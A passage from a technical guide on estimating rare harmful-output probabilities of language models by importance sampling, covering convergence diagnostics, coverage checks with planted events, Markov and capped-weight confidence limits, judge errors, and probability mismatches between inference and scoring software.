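When μ is unknown, evaluators usually check the estimated standard error. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that it cannot be a reliable test of convergence. For any tolerance, they found a single sample size at which the estimated variance is very probably below that tolerance, whatever the target, the proposal or the suitably scaled quantity being estimated. Hard problems can need arbitrarily more draws than easy ones, so the estimated variance can fall below the tolerance long before the estimate converges. The sample size in the proof is impractically large, about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but they also found misleading standard errors in ordinary simulations.

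Their alternative is the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples of the same size. They suggest accepting a sample size when this average is below a threshold such as 1%. In their coin-tossing example, it correctly showed that small samples had not converged. They also give a case where it fails, in which the proposal picks evenly among many points and one point holds just over half of the target's probability. Until the number of draws approaches the number of points, that point usually does not appear, so all the sampled weights are equal. The two-route failure has the same structure. Even averaged over infinitely many runs of 500 draws, the largest hit's share is only about 0.45%.

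*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) instead fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The distribution's shape parameter k measures how heavy the upper tail is. For positive k, the chance of a weight above x falls roughly as x^(−1/k). The variance is finite when k is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the method still converges at a useful rate, and above 0.7 its error estimates become unreliable. According to *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), the fit uses the largest S/5 or 3√S of the S weights, whichever is fewer, so 47 of 250. For a rare event, the evaluator should compute k over the hits, following the 2015 paper's advice to check the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest.

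When length is limited and every token has a positive probability, the weights of a language model's outputs are bounded, so their variance is finite. A high k is still a useful warning about the part of the tail that the draws have reached. For 200-token outputs with a log-weight variance of 10, k would be well above 0.7. But in a typical two-route run, every hit has the same weight, so there is no tail to fit.

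The method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values. This usually lowers the error, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. An evaluator who wants to use the confidence limits below will also need the raw estimate.

Another check is whether the weights of all draws, including misses, average close to 1, their expected value under the proposal. This can expose a programming error, such as scoring at the wrong temperature. It can barely detect that the proposal omits a route to a rare event, because omitting the whole event lowers the expected average by only μ. A very good proposal can also fail this check harmlessly, because a run with no misses has an average weight near zero.

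### Checks that bring in new information

All of these checks use the same draws that missed route B, so the evaluator needs other evidence to find it. A second proposal helps if it reaches the event in a different way. Retraining with the same search signal, or steering along the same direction with a different strength, may miss B again and produce the same wrong answer. When two unbiased estimates disagree by a large factor, the higher one is usually closer to the truth, because large overestimates are rare, unlike large underestimates. The evaluator can then combine the two proposals in a mixture.

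The evaluator can also check the proposal's coverage using a single event output found by red teaming, plain sampling or another model, by computing its weight p(y)/q(y). The output doesn't have to be an exact sample from the target model conditioned on the event, because the check only tests whether the proposal covers that output. A weight far above those of the sampled hits means the proposal covers that output poorly, although a single output may have too little probability to matter.

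The evaluator can also plant an event of known probability. Suppose they define a new target that sends the prompt to a second model once in 1,000 tries, and that this second model always complies, using route A half the time and route B the other half. The new μ must be at least 10⁻³. Reweighting the existing draws for this target gives only 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate misses about half of the probability. The test would pass if the second model used only route A, so the planted answers need to vary.

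The table applies each check to a typical run of 500 draws from the proposal steered toward A. In this run, about 250 draws are A and none are B.

| Check | Result | Reveals the missing route? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated standard error | 4.5% of the estimate | No |
| Effective sample size of the hits | 250 out of 250 | No |
| Largest hit's share of the hits' weight | 0.4% | No |
| Pareto k of the hits | No tail to fit | No |
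| Average weight of all draws | Within about 0.045 of 1 | No |
| Second proposal steered toward A | 10⁻⁵ again | No |
| Proposal steered toward B | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 30,000 plain samples | About 3 hits, against 0.3 predicted | Usually |
| Weight of one B from another source | 90, against 2 × 10⁻⁵ for A | Yes |
| Planted event that uses both routes | About half its known probability | Yes |

### Confidence limits in each direction

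A single run can support a lower limit on μ without any assumption about coverage. If an estimator is never negative and averages exactly μ, it can reach 20μ in at most 5% of runs, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above μ. This is Markov's inequality. It follows that, with 95% confidence,

μ ≥ μ̂/20.

An estimate of 10⁻⁵ supports a lower limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Independent runs tighten this limit considerably. The chance that three independent estimates all exceed 2.72 times the true value μ is at most 1/2.72³, or 5%, so with 95% confidence μ is at least the smallest of the three estimates divided by 2.72.

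The guarantee requires a fresh sample and does not cover self-normalized or smoothed estimates. It also fails if the evaluator runs many estimates and reports only the highest. If the evaluator estimates 25 rewordings of a query, dividing the highest estimate by 500 (25 × 20) instead of 20 restores 95% confidence.

Markov's inequality gives no upper limit on μ. If B had a probability of 1% instead of 9 × 10⁻⁵, a typical run would still consist of A and misses, and the estimate would still be 10⁻⁵. Only the weights of the misses would change, by about 1%, which is well within the noise. An upper limit requires draws that cannot systematically avoid a route, such as plain samples. Zero events in N plain samples put μ below about 3/N.

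Angell and colleagues' lowest nonzero estimate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². By Markov's inequality, μ for that query is at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. If none of their 10,000 plain samples for it was harmful, μ is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is nine orders of magnitude above the lower limit.

Capping the weights also makes an upper limit possible. In a defensive mixture that takes a share α of its draws from the target model, no weight exceeds 1/α. Multiplying each draw's contribution to the estimate by α gives a number X between 0 and 1 with average αμ. For any λ > 0, the average of exp(−λX) is then at most 1 − αμ(1 − exp(−λ)), because the exponential curve lies below the straight line between its values at 0 and 1. Applying Markov's inequality to the product over N independent draws gives, with 95% confidence,

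μ < (3 + λαS)/(αN(1 − exp(−λ))),

where S is the total weight of the hits and the evaluator chooses λ before sampling. When the hits have little total weight, a value such as λ = 5 makes this about 3/(αN), the limit that αN plain samples would give if they contained no event.

With α = 0.1, a typical 500-draw run in the two-route example gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵ and an upper limit of 6%, which is valid but hardly useful. Looser caps on the weights make the limit worse. If the proposal uses an even mixture at every token and switches back to the target model after ten tokens, weights can reach 1,024, so 1,000 draws are equivalent to about one plain sample and cannot give an upper limit below 1. Steering can make an estimate thousands of times more efficient, but without assumptions about coverage, an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ still requires about a billion plain samples.

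### Errors in the judge

Reweighting does not remove the judge's false positives. If the true rate of harm is 10⁻⁴, a judge that catches every harmful output but also flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs produces an estimate of about 1.1 × 10⁻³. Subtracting the false positives requires measuring their rate accurately. Even a standard error of 10⁻⁴, which is as large as the true rate of harm, would take about 100,000 hand-labeled harmless outputs.

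Steering can hide the problem. Suppose the steered model produces harm half the time, in the right proportions, and the evaluator draws 10,000 outputs.

| Flagged outputs | Number | Weight of each | Contribution to the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Harmless | 5 | 2 | 10⁻³ |

Five mistakes account for 91% of the estimate, but the judge would look excellent in a random check of the flagged outputs, because 99.9% of them are harmful. A smaller sample might contain no mistakes, and the estimate would then be close to the true rate of harm by luck. Reading the flagged outputs with the largest weights is therefore a quick and valuable check. Relabeling the five mistakes by hand would bring the estimate back to 10⁻⁴.

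Harmful outputs that the judge misses are harder to find. A judge might recognize harmful instructions when a steered model states them bluntly but miss them inside a long disclaimer, which could be how the target model usually gives them. The judge's accuracy on steered text would then overstate its accuracy on the target's text. To measure accuracy on the target's text, the evaluator should label a sample of the proposal's outputs, including unflagged ones, and weight each label by p(y)/q(y). This still misses harm in text that the proposal never generates.

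### When the probabilities are wrong

The importance weights also depend on the software. Evaluators often generate text with a fast inference engine and compute its probabilities with a separate program. If the text really comes from q′ but the evaluator divides by q, the average estimate is

Σ p(y) × q′(y)/q(y)

over the event outputs, instead of μ. A consistent error of 1% per token multiplies to a factor of about 150 over 500 tokens. Independent random errors of the same size mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 22% on each output and a bias of only a few percent in the average.

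Researchers have measured this mismatch in reinforcement learning, where one system generates the outputs and another trains the model on them. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) attributes it to differences in numerical precision, the order of additions and how the software combines operations, all of which change the rounding. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in token probability was small, but the largest could reach 1.0, which means one system gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

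Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, showed why unlikely tokens are the most sensitive. If the two systems differ by ε in a token's log-odds, and one gives it probability p, the ratio of their probabilities is

p + (1 − p) exp(ε).

With ε = 0.1, the ratio is off by 0.1% for a token of probability 0.99, but by more than 10% for one of probability 0.001. Rare events often depend on such unlikely tokens. In a dense model, the measured differences stayed close to zero. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, occasionally had large differences, partly because rounding can change which subnetworks the model uses. In one such model, exp(ε) averaged about 7 and its square averaged 9.2 million.

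Matching the numerical operations in both systems can remove the difference. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) achieved identical token probabilities for Qwen3-8B in a generation engine and a training system. A simpler precaution is to record the proposal's probabilities as it draws each token, then score a few outputs again with the other program. The target's probabilities should come from the version that users will get, even if it runs at reduced precision.

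*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes two more sources of error. Converting tokens to text and back can produce a different token sequence, with a different probability, so the evaluator should keep the original token IDs. The software may also report probabilities from a different distribution than the one it sampled from, for instance when it uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

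Top-p sampling changes the target model as well as the reported probabilities. If every sequence that produces the event contains a token the cutoff removes, μ becomes zero. μ can rise if the event uses only tokens that remain, because their probabilities are rescaled. With p = 0.95, rescaling multiplies each token's probability by up to 1/0.95, which compounds to a factor of up to 13 over 50 tokens. An estimate made without the cutoff can therefore be too high or too low for a service that uses one.

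### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge an estimate:

- the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, numerical precision and software used for sampling and scoring
- the definition of the event, the judge and its cutoff, and the result of reading the flagged outputs with the largest weights
- how the evaluator built the proposal, what search signal or examples they used, and whether the final draws were fresh
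- the number of draws and hits, and the separate estimate from each independently built proposal
- the effective sample size of the hits, the largest weight's share, Pareto k and the average weight of all draws
- the weights of event outputs found by other means, and the results on planted events or events of known probability with outputs of similar length
- the lower limit from Markov's inequality and the upper limit from plain or capped samples, stated separately from the estimate
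- the total compute, including the search for a proposal and any failed attempts
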